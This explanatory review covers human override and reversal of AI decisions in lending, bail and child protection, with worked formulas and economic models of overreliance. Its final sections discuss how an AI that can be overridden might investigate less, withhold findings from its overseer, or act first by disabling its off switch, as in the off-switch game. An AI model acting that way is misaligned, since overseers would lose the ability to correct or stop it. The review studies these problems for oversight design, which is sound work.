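# Human override and reversal of AI decisions: effects on decision quality and the use of private information

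## What it means to override an AI decision, and when it raises accuracy

A human override occurs when a person replaces an AI system's recommendation or decision with their own before it takes effect. Undoing a decision afterwards, on review or appeal, is a reversal. Organisations that use AI to grant loans or advise on bail often let people do one or both, usually because the person may have private information, meaning evidence relevant to the case that the system lacks. But people also make mistakes, so letting them override or reverse decisions can make those decisions worse as well as better.

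*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a small-business lender in Zhejiang, China, whose AI system processes more than 20,000 variables about an applicant and recommends approval or denial, along with an amount, an interest rate and a term. A loan officer then meets the applicant online for about half an hour, makes the final decision and has to write down the reasons for it. One officer noted that a borrower expected a legal dispute to end within a month or two, after which the business would bring in cash again. A scoring model can use the record of a lawsuit, but the officer learned that this one was expected to end soon by talking to the borrower. Another officer noted that a borrower's son backed the family firm and might help to repay the loan.

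The system had recommended denying 60.9% of the 18,490 approved loans in the study. Chen and colleagues put the average profit per loan at 13,153 yuan under the officers' decisions, compared with 12,109 yuan if the company had followed the system. But the officers made the result worse on about 43% of the loans. The 12,109 figure is an estimate, because the company never made these loans on the system's terms. The researchers assumed, for instance, that borrowers would have defaulted just as often under those terms, and that money from refused loans would have gone to other borrowers at the previous month's average rate.

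### Five rights, and the law that requires them

"Override" in ordinary use covers several powers, and much of the difference between them lies in what happens if the person does nothing.

The weakest override right is the right to ignore advice. A risk score given to a judge before a bail hearing, for example, has no force until the judge acts. A right to adjust an output lets a person change a figure instead of accepting or rejecting it whole. Costello, Down and Mehta tested this right in a randomized field experiment with 428 lenders, some of whom could use their own judgment to modify a machine-generated credit assessment. The Zhejiang officers also have this right, and on average they lent more than the system recommended, at lower interest rates and for longer terms.

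With a right of veto, the default is the opposite. The system's decision takes effect unless somebody blocks it, so an inattentive person leaves the decision to the system. These three all count as overrides because people use them before the decision takes effect. A right to reverse is used afterwards, when the applicant has already lost the loan or the defendant has already spent a night in jail, but new evidence may have turned up by then. The right to switch a system off applies to the whole system rather than a single case, so it removes the good decisions along with the bad ones.

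The European Union has written most of these rights into law. Article 14 of its AI Act (current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page) covers "high-risk" systems, a legal class that includes many uses in employment, credit and law enforcement. Providers must supply these systems in a form that lets the people overseeing them decide not to use them, "disregard, override or reverse" their output, and halt them with a "stop" button or something similar. For remote biometric identification, with exceptions for policing and border control, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, so the match can't be used if they do nothing.

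Article 14's stated aim is to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. It also calls for overseers to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on a system's output. It does not require evidence that overrides improve decisions. The researcher Ben Green has argued that people often cannot carry out the oversight such mandates require.

The duties do not apply yet either. An amending regulation postponed them when it came into force on 27 July 2026 (official text reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* confirms that they now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses in the Act's Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that fall under Annex I. Credit assessment is in the first group, as the National Law Review notes, and its original date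 was 2 August 2026. A system already on the market when its date arrives is exempt unless its design later changes significantly, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

### A test for accuracy

Take decisions with two possible answers, approve or refuse, and suppose for the moment that both kinds of mistake cost the same. Let *a* be the AI-alone benchmark: the share of cases the system would get right if nobody could change its decisions. People override a share *r* of all cases. Because there are only two answers, an override always flips the outcome, and so it either corrects an error or creates one. Let *q* be the share of overrides that correct an error. Corrections then add *rq* to accuracy and fresh errors subtract *r*(1 − *q*), which gives

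accuracy with overrides = *a* + *rq* − *r*(1 − *q*) = *a* + *r*(2*q* − 1).

Suppose a system decides 85 of 100 cases correctly and people override 20 of the 100. If *q*, the share of overrides that correct an error, is 0.6, people fix 12 errors and reverse 8 correct decisions, which leaves 89 cases correct. If *q* is 0.4, they fix 8 errors and reverse 12 correct decisions, which leaves 81.

The break-even point is *q* = 0.5, however accurate the system is and however often people override it. A person who picked the 20 cases at random would correct an error only 15% of the time, because the system errs in 15% of cases, and accuracy would drop to 71%. To raise accuracy, people have to find the system's mistakes at more than three times the rate expected by chance.

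The system's error rate also limits how many overrides can be useful, so *rq* cannot exceed 1 − *a*. If people override more than twice as often as the system errs, accuracy must fall. Suppose the lender upgrades to a system that is right 95% of the time and the staff go on overriding 20 cases in 100. Even if they correct all 5 errors, they spoil 15 sound decisions and leave 85 right, so an override rate that suited the old system lowers accuracy under the new one.

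Evidence from another lender is consistent with this. In the Arizona State University interview *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), information-systems researcher Tian Lu describes a field experiment with loan evaluators and an algorithm that was already highly accurate. A few well-chosen corrections produced the gains, while excessive disagreement made decisions worse. Evaluators who could see the main factors behind a recommendation did not disagree much more often than the others, but their overrides were better, so in the formula *r* stayed about the same and *q* rose.

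Equal costs are the least realistic assumption here. Lu separates two errors in lending: approving a borrower who later defaults, and refusing one who would have repaid. Write *D* for the cost of the default and *R* for the cost of the wrongful refusal. An officer who turns a denial into an approval saves *R* when right and loses *D* when wrong, so the override pays only if *qR* is greater than (1 − *q*)*D*, that is, if

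*q* > *D* / (*D* + *R*).

For an officer who turns an approval into a refusal, the threshold is *R* / (*D* + *R*). If a default costs four times as much as a wrongful refusal, this threshold is 20%, and the threshold for turning a refusal into an approval is 80%.

With those costs, overrides that raise accuracy can leave the lender worse off, and overrides that lower it can leave the lender better off. If all 20 overrides turn denials into approvals and 12 are right, accuracy rises to 89%, but the lender saves 12 units and loses 32. If all 20 turn approvals into denials and only 8 are right, accuracy falls to 81%, but the lender saves 32 units and loses 12. Any count of good and bad overrides therefore needs to separate the two directions. In Lu's experiment, the collaboration reduced wrongful denials without significantly increasing risky approvals, which is an improvement whatever the ratio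 of costs.

### When the person should prevail

The formula scores a batch of overrides after the fact. An officer reviewing a single file needs a rule for deciding whether to override, and Bayes' rule gives one under two assumptions. The first is even prior odds, meaning that the two answers were equally likely before any evidence. The second is independence, meaning that, whichever answer is correct, a mistake in the system's output makes a mistake in the person's evidence neither more nor less likely.

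Say the system is right with probability *a*, the person's evidence points the right way with probability *p*, and the two disagree. Either the person is right and the system wrong, which has probability *p*(1 − *a*), or the reverse holds, with probability (1 − *p*)*a*. Dividing one by the other gives the odds in the person's favour:

[*p* / (1 − *p*)] ÷ [*a* / (1 − *a*)].

The person should override the system only if this ratio is above 1, meaning that the odds on their own evidence exceed the odds on the system's output. A system that is right 85% of the time has odds of about 5.7 to 1. An officer with a hunch that is right 70% of the time has odds of 2.3 to 1 and should defer to the system, because acting on the hunch would be right in only 29% of such disagreements. An officer with a clue that is right 95% of the time has odds of 19 to 1 and should override, because acting on the clue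 would be right in 77% of them. The 29% and 77% are the values of *q* for these two kinds of override.

Odds are useful here because the odds from independent pieces of evidence can be multiplied. Two independent 70% hunches that agree give combined odds of about 5.4 to 1, slightly below the system's, and a third would outweigh the system. The thresholds above then account for the cost of each kind of error. If defaults are four times as costly as wrongful refusals, even the 95% clue does not justify approving a loan against the system's advice, because the resulting 77% chance of repayment is below the 80% threshold. But the 70% hunch is enough to justify refusing a loan that the system would have approved.

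A person who sets weak evidence aside has therefore done nothing wrong. An officer who follows the system despite a 70% hunch makes the better choice on the evidence, even if the system turns out to be mistaken. Discounting evidence, by contrast, means giving it less weight than its reliability warrants. The officer who has the 95% clue and follows the system anyway, when both kinds of error are equally bad, has discounted the clue, which is overreliance. Overriding the system because of the 70% hunch discounts the system's evidence, which is underreliance. A low override rate therefore cannot show by itself that people are failing to use what they know, because they may not know much that the system lacks.

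Independence is the more likely of the two assumptions to fail in practice. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) model a person and an AI system that share some sources, including the case where the person treats the system's output as separate evidence. Their example is a physician who counts key test results twice, not realising that the system's recommendation already incorporates them.

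The same mistake can inflate an officer's confidence. Suppose an officer is about 95% sure of a borrower, based on bank records that favor the borrower 8 to 1 and an interview that does so 7 to 3. If the system has already processed the records, only the interview is new. Its 7-to-3 odds amount to the same 70% hunch as before, so the officer should defer to the system. Only evidence that the system's output does not already reflect should count toward an override.

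The Zhejiang data also support this, though only with correlations. Officers added more profit on loans where their notes mentioned family support, and less on loans where they had asked for documents that the system had already processed. Chen and colleagues interpret these requests as a sign of algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on an algorithm even when it performs better, but double counting the information in those documents would produce the same correlation.

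### Compared with what

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between decisions made by a person alone, by an AI alone, and by a person with the AI's recommendation. Studies of overrides can compare the third with the first to measure what the AI contributes, or with the second to measure what the person contributes. The formula above uses the comparison with the AI alone, with *a* as the starting point.

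Comparing the person and AI together with the person alone can lead to the opposite conclusion from comparing them with the AI alone. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), a review of research on collaboration between people and AI, cites a case in which people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 69%. Together they were 14 percentage points more accurate than people alone but 4 points less accurate than the AI alone, the same loss that overriding 20% of cases with a *q* of 0.4 would produce. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, reports a similar result from a 2019 study by Ben Green and Yiling Chen. People who saw an algorithm's advice predicted better than people who did not, but still did significantly worse than the algorithm.

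Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled experiments from 420 papers in which people worked with generative AI. On average, people with AI scored 0.53 standard deviations (Hedges' *g*) above people alone, but 0.35 below whichever was better, the person alone or the AI alone. The same team's 2024 meta-analysis, mostly of older kinds of AI, found a gain of 0.64 and a shortfall of 0.23.

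These experiments include many forms of joint work besides overriding, and their results vary widely, so the averages are a poor guide to any one workplace. Only 171 of the 1,955 measured effects come from experiments that also tested the AI working alone. The rest can show whether AI helped people, but not whether people's control over the outcome helped or hurt.

The AI is sometimes less accurate than the person using it, and overrides can then improve on its decisions. In Dane County, Wisconsin, Ben-Michael and colleagues randomly chose the bail cases in which a judge saw a risk-assessment tool's recommendation. The judge departed from it in about a quarter of those cases, usually towards leniency. Seeing the recommendation did not significantly improve the judge's decisions. Following it in every case would have tended to produce worse decisions than the judge made with or without it,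 mainly by imposing cash bail on people who would have stayed out of trouble.

That second comparison was harder because no defendant in the trial faced the tool's decision alone, and because a court cannot observe how someone would have behaved under the decision it did not make (the selective labels problem). Ben-Michael and colleagues could therefore only calculate upper and lower bounds on the difference between the tool and the judge. For failure to appear in court and for new violent crime, those bounds were narrow enough to show that the tool alone made significantly more errors.

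## Models of the person who holds the override

The odds rule in the previous section specifies when a person should override the system, but it assumes that the person wants what the organisation wants, has already examined the case, knows which evidence the system has used, faces no personal consequences for disagreeing with it, and knows how often it is right. Economists and management researchers have built models that drop these assumptions one at a time. In each model, a person has the final say, but useful information can still fail to inform the decision.

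### Different aims

*Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions* (Xu, 2024) models an organisation that wants good decisions (the principal) and a person who may make them (the agent). There are two possible states of the world and two possible actions. Both parties see an algorithm's prediction, and the agent also has private information. In each case, the principal either acts on the prediction or delegates the decision to the agent. Both reason by Bayes' rule and know each other's preferences, which differ only in how sure each needs to be before acting.

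Xu's example is the child-protection service in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where reports of maltreatment with the highest risk scores go straight to investigation and a social worker decides the rest. Xu supposes that investigating takes effort, so the worker investigates too few reports. For example, the county might want to investigate whenever the chance of maltreatment is above 30%, and the worker only when it is above 60%, so they disagree about reports between those figures.

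Delegation then helps the county only if the worker's information can lead to two different decisions that the county would also make with that information. One possible finding has to bring the chance below 30%, and another above 60%. The worker's information must therefore be strong relative to the gap between their aims. If it isn't, the county does at least as well by acting on the prediction alone.

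A better-informed worker can therefore make worse decisions. Suppose the algorithm gives each of 200 reports a 70% chance of being a real case, and a needless investigation counts as a loss of 3 units and a missed case as a loss of 7, which produces the county's 30% cutoff. A worker who knows very little more than the algorithm will investigate every report, wasting 60 investigations for a total loss of 180 units. A worker who knows somewhat more might be able to sort the reports into 100 with a 50% chance and 100 with a 90% chance. That worker drops the first hundred, missing 50 real cases, and wastes 10 investigations on the rest, for a total loss of 380. A still better-informed worker, who can sort the reports into 50 with a 10% chance and 150 with a 90% chance, misses only 5 cases and wastes 15 investigations, for a total loss of 80.

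A county that is free to keep decisions for itself never loses from having a better-informed worker, because it can always go back to investigating everything, but a county that must delegate can lose. Xu proves that if the worker's aims differ at all from the county's and the worker's information is imperfect, there are predictions at which delegating is strictly worse than acting on the algorithm alone. The proof does not show how common such predictions are. Xu applies the result to Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, reading it as a duty always to delegate. This reading overstates the duty, but a person who may overrule any case holds the final decision in all of them, so the same concern applies.

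A more informative algorithm can also make decisions worse, by leading the worker to disregard a useful clue. Suppose a worker has 200 reports, each with a 30% chance of being a real case, and the worker's own clue about each is right 80% of the time. Without an algorithm, a worrying clue raises the chance to 63% and the worker investigates, while a reassuring clue lowers it to 10%. The worker misses 12 of the 60 real cases and wastes 28 investigations, for a total loss of 168. If an algorithm then correctly separates the reports into 100 with a 20% chance and 100 with a 40% chance, a worrying clue in the lower group raises the chance only to 50%. That is high enough for the county to want an investigation but not for the worker to open one, so the worker drops the whole group and misses its 20 real cases. The total loss rises to 232. The county can't fix this by taking the lower group away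 from the worker, because investigating all of it would produce an even larger loss.

Xu's remedy is an algorithm that gives full information in one direction and less in the other. In this example, the low score would go no lower than about 27%, the lowest figure at which the worker would still investigate after seeing a worrying clue. If the algorithm can reach near-certainty, full information is best again, because people with different cutoffs agree about extreme cases. The designer must know the worker's preferences to apply the remedy, and Xu concedes that biases are hard to separate from private information in real data. Users might also stop trusting the score if they notice that it leaves out information.

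### The cost of checking

People who share the organisation's aims may still not do the work of finding out what they could know. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, model someone who sees an AI's confidence and then chooses between accepting its answer and working the case out alone. Write *g* for the person's reward for a correct answer, *c* for the penalty for a wrong one, and *e* for the effort of working alone. The AI is right with probability *a*, and the person would be right with probability *p* after doing the work. Accepting is worth *ag* − (1 − *a*)*c* on average, and working alone is worth *pg* − (1 − *p*)*c* − *e*. The person does best to accept whenever

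*a* ≥ *p* − *e* / (*g* + *c*).

With a reward of 6, a penalty of 4 and an effort cost of 1, the last term is 0.1. Someone who would be right 88% of the time therefore accepts the answers of an AI that is right 80% of the time, and gives up 8 correct answers in every 100, despite knowing both accuracies and having no bias towards machines. The person keeps what the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole call formal authority, while the AI has real authority.

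Holstein and colleagues treat this as a misalignment of incentives, but whether it is a mistake depends on who bears the effort and the consequences. If 6 and 4 are the full value of the decision, an 8-point gain in accuracy is worth 0.8, less than the effort of 1, so accepting is sensible. Accepting becomes a problem when the person bears all of the effort but only a small share of the consequences, like a loan officer whose pay hardly changes when the lender loses a large sum.

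They propose correcting the distortion with a bonus for correct answers that people reach alone. With a bonus of *t*, the condition becomes *a* ≥ *p* + (*tp* − *e*) / (*g* + *c*), and the distortion disappears when *t* = *e* / *p*, or about 1.14 in the example. The right bonus is difficult to set because it depends on how hard the case is.

They tested the idea on 180 people, who sorted 30 distorted photographs into 16 categories. In ten of the photographs people and the AI tended to do equally well, in ten the AI did better, and in ten people did better. Everyone saw how confident the AI was, in four bands, and a five-minute limit made effort costly. The researchers compared three pay schemes with the same maximum of £1.80:

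- 6p for every correct answer, however the participant reached it;
- 3p for every correct answer, and 3p more if the participant had worked alone;
- 3p for every correct answer, and 6p more for working alone, but only on photographs where the AI had low confidence.

The targeted bonus reduced overreliance and raised the joint accuracy of people and AI. The flat bonus led people to pursue the bonus at the expense of accuracy. In the model, this happens because someone with a 60% chance of being right earns 3.6p on average by working alone, but at most 3p by accepting the AI's answer, even if the AI is never wrong. Unless saving the effort is worth more than 0.6p to them, they should ignore the AI. A flat bonus can thus replace overreliance with underreliance. Participants and the AI looked at the same photographs, so the experiment tests whether people will do the work, but provides little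 evidence about what happens when they know something the AI does not.

In practice a person can also check a little and then stop. In *Does AI Help or Harm?*, Chen, Lin and Huang (2026) model a person who gets AI advice without effort and can then gather as much further evidence as they like before acting. Evidence that removes more uncertainty takes more effort to gather. The researchers reason that organisations often can't observe this effort, so they don't subtract it when measuring the quality of the final decision.

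They prove that advice never lowers the average quality of decisions when there are only two possible truths, such as repayment or default, whatever the payoffs. With three possible truths, it can. In their example, a doctor is considering a treatment that is worth +3 for the 10% of patients who are severe cases, +1 for the 30% who are low-risk cases, and −3 for the 60% who have a condition that makes it harmful. Treating nobody is worth 0, and treating exactly the right patients would be worth 0.6 per patient. Without AI, the doctor orders tests and achieves 0.364, at a testing cost of 0.244. An AI then identifies the severe cases perfectly, and the doctor treats them. Among the remaining patients, harm is twice as likely as benefit and three times as large, so further tests no longer seem worth their cost and the doctor treats none of them. The quality of decisions falls by 17.6%, to 0.3,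 because low-risk patients whom tests would have identified go untreated. After testing costs, however, the doctor is better off, with 0.3 instead of 0.12.

The guarantee for two possible truths appears to contradict the earlier example, in which accuracy fell from 88% to 80%, but the two differ in how much checking people can choose to do. Chen, Lin and Huang assume that people can do any amount of checking and that the effort required depends on how much uncertainty it removes, so a person who already has good advice can become a little more certain with little effort. Someone who must either redo a whole file or leave it alone may skip a laborious check that would have raised accuracy. Loan officers and caseworkers often seem to face this all-or-nothing choice, so the guarantee is less reassuring than it looks.

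Advice can also draw attention away from the distinctions that matter most. In another of their examples, with three high-stakes categories and one routine one, advice that a case is probably routine has this effect, though the loss is only about 0.6%. They also prove that whenever some advice does harm, advice can be made steadily more informative in a way that first lowers decision quality and then raises it. Making advice easier to interpret can lower quality too, because people absorb it more fully and then stop checking.

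### Evidence counted twice

The officer in the previous section became too confident by counting bank records twice. Amin and colleagues calculate how much this error, which they call correlation neglect, worsens numerical estimates. In their model, the person and the AI each average some sources from a common pool. All sources are equally accurate, and their errors are independent. The person knows how accurate the AI is but ignores the overlap between their sources.

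Suppose a valuer estimates the price of a house from nine sources and a general idea of local prices, which is worth one more source. If a single source has an average squared error of 1, these ten equal pieces of evidence give an error of 0.100. An AI has four sources, three of which the valuer already has. Correct pooling would use eleven pieces of evidence and give an error of 0.091. The valuer instead counts the AI's estimate as four new sources, for an apparent total of 14. Each of the three shared sources then has a weight of 2/14, and each of the other eight pieces of evidence has a weight of 1/14. The error is the sum of the squared weights, 20/196, or 0.102, which is slightly higher than the valuer's error without the AI.

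The AI added one useful new source, but the valuation got slightly worse. The weight on each of the valuer's six private sources fell from 1/11 to 1/14, so the valuer discounted them without ever doubting them.

Write *n* for the number of the AI's sources, *s* for the share of them that the person already has, and *T* for the apparent total. The error is then

1/*T* + 2*sn*/*T*².

When less than half of the AI's evidence overlaps with the person's, its advice always helps. Above one half, the advice helps only when *n* exceeds 2*s* − 1 times the evidence the person began with, and does harm when *n* is below that. With the valuer's three-quarters overlap, the AI needs more than five sources to help. Once it has about eleven, it does better alone than the valuer does with its help. If the overlap were above 95%, the valuer with the AI would never beat both the valuer alone and the AI alone.

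The formula also implies that double counting can raise the error by at most one-eighth above what the person would have achieved alone, whatever the overlap. If AI advice makes people much worse than that, double counting can't be the only cause. The loss can be larger when compared with the AI alone, and Amin and colleagues conclude that as AI improves, automation eventually outperforms a person with AI advice. That conclusion assumes that the person never learns to allow for the overlap and that the AI can keep finding new sources. A person who did allow for the overlap would always improve on the AI's accuracy.

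There is some evidence that people have this habit. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) found that radiologists treated AI predictions as independent of their own information. The radiologists also gave those predictions too little weight, which this model leaves out.

### A price for disagreeing

McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, assume that people interpret the evidence correctly but that a mistake hurts them more if they made it against the machine's recommendation. For example, a judge might assign a loss of 1 to jailing a harmless defendant and a loss of 3 to releasing one who reoffends or fails to appear. The judge should then release anyone whose chance of reoffending or failing to appear is at most 1/(1 + 3), or 25%. If an algorithm recommends jail and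 the judge expects an extra personal loss of 3 should a released defendant reoffend or fail to appear, the threshold drops to 1/(1 + 3 + 3), about 14%. Defendants between 14% and 25% go to jail because the judge fears that extra loss, even after fully accounting for the information in the recommendation.

One reason to expect such a penalty is that failed overrides invite audits, lawsuits and criticism, while a doctor who followed the standard recommendation has a defence. The other is loss aversion, the tendency to feel losses more strongly than equal gains. If people take the recommended action as their reference point and weigh losses twice as heavily as gains, the extra penalty equals the loss from the mistake itself, which is the 3 in the example. Judges probably face more pressure over releasing a defendant who reoffends, which makes news, than over jailing someone needlessly, which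 goes unnoticed.

In the model, people follow recommendations more than they should, which raises the organisation's losses. The losses can rise so much that giving no recommendation would be better. Suppose a judge is right 80% of the time but never certain, and wants above all to avoid overruling the machine and being wrong. The judge will always copy the machine, so if the machine is right 55% of the time, the judge's accuracy falls from 80% to 55%.

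The harm can also be slight. In one of McLaughlin and Spiess's examples, the judge and the algorithm each observe a random number between 0 and 1, and the defendant will cause trouble if the two add up to at least 1. The algorithm recommends jail when its own number is above one half. With the costs above, the judge's average loss is 0.375 without a recommendation. The recommendation cuts that loss nearly in half, to 0.193, and would cut it to 0.188 if the judge had no fear of contradicting it.

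Their main proposal is to let the algorithm answer "don't know" in borderline cases. If it does so for the middle third of its range, the loss in the example falls to 0.128. Most of that gain comes from the extra information, because the judge learns from a "don't know" that the algorithm's number was in the middle. The rest comes from the judge being able to use private information without having to contradict a recommendation. More generally, they prove that with this third option, a designer can always find a policy that does at least as well as both the person alone and the AI alone.

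Replacing recommendations with risk scores does not solve the problem, because people can read a high score as a recommendation. Hiding scores near the cutoff removes information, which could only harm a fearless judge's decisions, but hiding a narrow band of scores can still improve a fearful judge's decisions on balance.

These results depend on the judge not being blamed for mistakes that follow a "don't know" message. If an employer punishes those mistakes too, withholding a recommendation loses much of its advantage. The model also assumes that the judge and the organisation agree about everything else. If the judge is too lenient to begin with, as in Xu's model, the fear of overruling a jail recommendation might improve decisions.

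### Learning only from the cases one acts on

In the models so far, people know how accurate the AI is. De Véricourt and Gurkan (2023), in *Is Your Machine Better Than You?*, ask whether a supervisor could learn this. Their example is a doctor who decides whether to perform a biopsy on each of a series of patients. The doctor forms an opinion and sees a machine's prediction. When the two disagree, the doctor decides based on a current belief about which is more accurate. A biopsy reveals the correct diagnosis. ESMT Berlin's *Machines can make better decisions than humans* explains that without a biopsy, the doctor does not learn whether the machine was right, so trust in it does not change.

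A numerical example shows how this goes wrong. Suppose the doctor detects 80% of cancers and raises a false alarm for 20% of healthy patients. The machine is either a better type, which detects 90% and has a 10% false alarm rate, or a worse type, for which the rates are 70% and 30%. One patient in five has cancer, and a biopsy is worthwhile when the chance of cancer is at least 20%. Under these assumptions, the doctor does best to follow the machine whenever it seems more likely than not to be the better type.

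Suppose the machine is the better type and the doctor trusts it. Among 1,000 patients it flags 180 of the 200 who have cancer and 80 of the 800 who don't, and the doctor performs 260 biopsies. Each cancer that a biopsy confirms multiplies the odds that the machine is the better type by 90/70, or about 1.29. Each false alarm cuts those odds to a third (10/30). Together, the 180 confirmed cancers and 80 false alarms lower the odds. The machine also correctly cleared 720 healthy patients, which would count strongly in its favour, but the doctor doesn't biopsy them and so never learns that it was right.

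Trust therefore falls until the doctor starts overruling the machine. The doctor then biopsies patients who look suspicious to the doctor, including some whom the machine had cleared. These biopsies reveal the machine's correct all-clears as well as its correct alarms, so trust recovers, the doctor goes back to following the machine, and the cycle starts again. De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that the doctor's belief never settles if the condition is rare enough, which with these accuracies means that fewer than about 33% of patients have it.

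When the condition is common, the doctor can form a lasting false belief about the machine. Suppose 80% of patients need a procedure, the doctor acts when the chance of needing it is at least 80%, and the machine is of the worse type. Out of 1,000 patients, the machine correctly flags 560 of the 800 who need the procedure and wrongly flags 60 of the other 200. If the doctor trusts the machine and acts on its flags, the successes outweigh the false alarms, and trust grows. The 240 patients it missed don't have the procedure, so they never count against it. Early luck can decide which belief becomes permanent, because if the first few cases had gone badly, the doctor might have returned to personal judgement and correctly concluded that the machine was worse. With these accuracies, the false belief can last whenever more than about 65% of patients need the procedure.

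The model assumes no dislike of machines, although the doctor who keeps going back and forth might look algorithm-averse to an observer. The same patterns remain when moderate mistrust is added. The doctor faces the same selective labels problem that hampers researchers who study overrides, and each decision the doctor makes can make it worse or better.

The model's weak point is its assumption that the doctor learns nothing from cases without a biopsy. In the first example, the better type of machine clears 74% of patients and the worse type 62%, so counting each machine's alarms would help to tell them apart. The share of alarms that biopsies confirm would also help, since it is 69% for the better type and 37% for the worse. A hospital that kept these counts could escape the trap. Missed cancers also tend to be discovered eventually, which the model rules out. The model fits bail or hiring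 better in this respect, because nobody learns how a jailed defendant or a rejected applicant would have done.

### Telling the models apart

All five mechanisms can lead a person to follow an AI system despite having better evidence. A record of this isn't enough to tell which mechanism caused it, but the mechanisms cause errors in different cases, and different remedies would help.

| Mechanism | Where the errors should fall | What should reduce them |
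|---|---|---|
| Different aims (Xu) | On the side the person prefers, whatever the AI recommends | Changing what the person gains or loses from each action |
| Cost of checking (Holstein and colleagues) | On cases that take a lot of work, wherever the AI is wrong | Cheaper checks, or pay for independent work where the AI is weak |
| Double counting (Amin and colleagues) | On cases where the AI repeats evidence the person already has | Showing which sources the AI used |
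| Price for disagreeing (McLaughlin and Spiess) | On the side the AI recommends | Removing the blame for failed overrides |
| Learning from acted-on cases (de Véricourt and Gurkan) | In phases that depend on the person's own past decisions | Checking outcomes in cases where nobody acted |

Several of these predictions conflict directly, so experiments can separate them:

- **Wording.** Give two groups the same risk score and add an explicit recommendation for only one. If the recommendation contains no new information, only the price for disagreeing predicts a difference.
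- **Pay.** Raise the reward for accuracy. People who had been saving effort should check more and override more often where they are the better judge. People who count evidence twice already believe they are doing their best, so their errors should remain.
- **Effort.** Record how many tests people order or files they open. Only the models of costly checking predict that good advice will reduce this number directly.
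- **Experience.** Let people make many decisions and reveal every outcome to half of them. If faulty learning is the cause, that half should come to trust the AI about as much as it deserves, while the others may never do so.
- **Silence.** Withhold the AI's output in different places. Xu's model favours softening scores that would talk a reluctant person out of acting. The double-counting model favours withholding a weak AI's advice altogether where it mostly repeats what people know, and the model of recommendations favours silence in borderline cases.

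## Models of the AI system that can be overridden

The models in the previous section take the AI system's output as given and describe what a person does with it. But the possibility of being overridden can also change how the system behaves. It may investigate less, withhold findings, or act before anyone can stop it, and a system that learns from experience may learn the wrong lesson from being stopped. The oldest relevant model is about two people in a firm.

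### Why investigate if the boss may overrule you?

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) models a superior and a subordinate who have to choose among several projects. At first neither knows what any project would pay off. Each decides how hard to investigate, and an investigation reveals either all the payoffs or none of them. The subordinate then proposes a project. If the superior has learned the payoffs, they choose the project they prefer, whatever the proposal was. Otherwise they accept the proposal, because a blind choice could turn out much worse.

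The superior is informed with probability *E*, and the subordinate gains *b* from getting their own favourite project. The subordinate's findings matter only when the superior has none, so the subordinate's expected benefit from being informed is (1 − *E*)*b*. The subordinate increases their effort until the expected gain from a little more would only just make up for the extra work. They therefore investigate less when the superior is more likely to be informed.

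Suppose the superior's favourite project is worth 1 to the superior, the subordinate's favourite is worth 0.8 to the superior, and the subordinate chooses enough effort to become informed with probability 1 − *E*, where *E* is the probability that the superior is informed. If the superior never investigates, the subordinate is always informed and the superior gets 0.8. If the superior is informed half the time, so is the subordinate. The superior then gets 1 in half of all cases, 0.8 in a quarter, and nothing in the remaining quarter, when neither is informed, for an average of 0.7. If the subordinate were still always informed, the average would be 0.9. With these numbers, investigating is better for the superior than staying ignorant only if the superior becomes informed more than 75% of the time, even if investigating takes no effort.

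A superior can therefore gain by staying uninformed, but the subordinate has to believe it. Aghion and Tirole remark that a plan to play golf instead would not be credible. Taking on more subordinates than the superior can properly supervise is credible, and in their model a firm of optimal size always overloads its managers. Another solution is to let the superior stop a project only after it has begun, and only at some loss to themselves. They will then intervene only when a lot is at stake, so the subordinate keeps part of the incentive to investigate. This right of reversal falls between a right to override and full delegation.

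The subordinate may also withhold information that would help the superior investigate. In the model, this happens when the two disagree so much that the subordinate would rather keep the superior uninformed and get their own way.

Checking discourages effort only when the subordinate's job is to find something out and the superior may make the finding worthless. Aghion and Tirole note that more checking improves behaviour when both sides know in advance what counts as misconduct, as with embezzlement.

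Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, apply Aghion and Tirole's model to AI. In earlier models of human control, the AI system generally predicted interventions from people's past behavior. Aghion and Tirole's model implies that the system's beliefs about what the person knows should matter too. Designers might then face a trade-off, because giving people the information they need for meaningful oversight could weaken the system's performance. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call such implications speculative, since they concern AI that can act strategically to resist control. They also consider the analogy with employees imperfect, because employees arrive with their own interests, whereas a designer sets an AI system's goal, so the designer's and the system's goals should in principle match. The goals conflict when the reward the designer specified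 differs from what the designer meant, which Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield consider routine and largely unavoidable.

A second weakness of the model is that it assumes investigating takes effort, and many AI systems have no comparable effort to save. The Zhejiang lender's system processes its 20,000 variables whether or not an officer is likely to overrule it. The effect could appear in a system that decides for itself how many files to read, if its training penalised long searches and rewarded only the proposals that people adopted. A designer could correct this by rewarding the search itself, which is easier to record for software than for an employee. The model may better fit people whose decisions a machine can overturn, such as tennis umpires reviewed by the Hawk-Eye ball-tracking system.

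### The off-switch game

A system that acts on its own can also avoid being overridden. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that aims to benefit a person but is unsure how much a possible action is worth to them. The robot has three options. It can act at once, for example by disabling its off switch first. It can announce the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off. Or it can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Waiting is deference because the robot leaves the final choice to the person when it could have acted itself.

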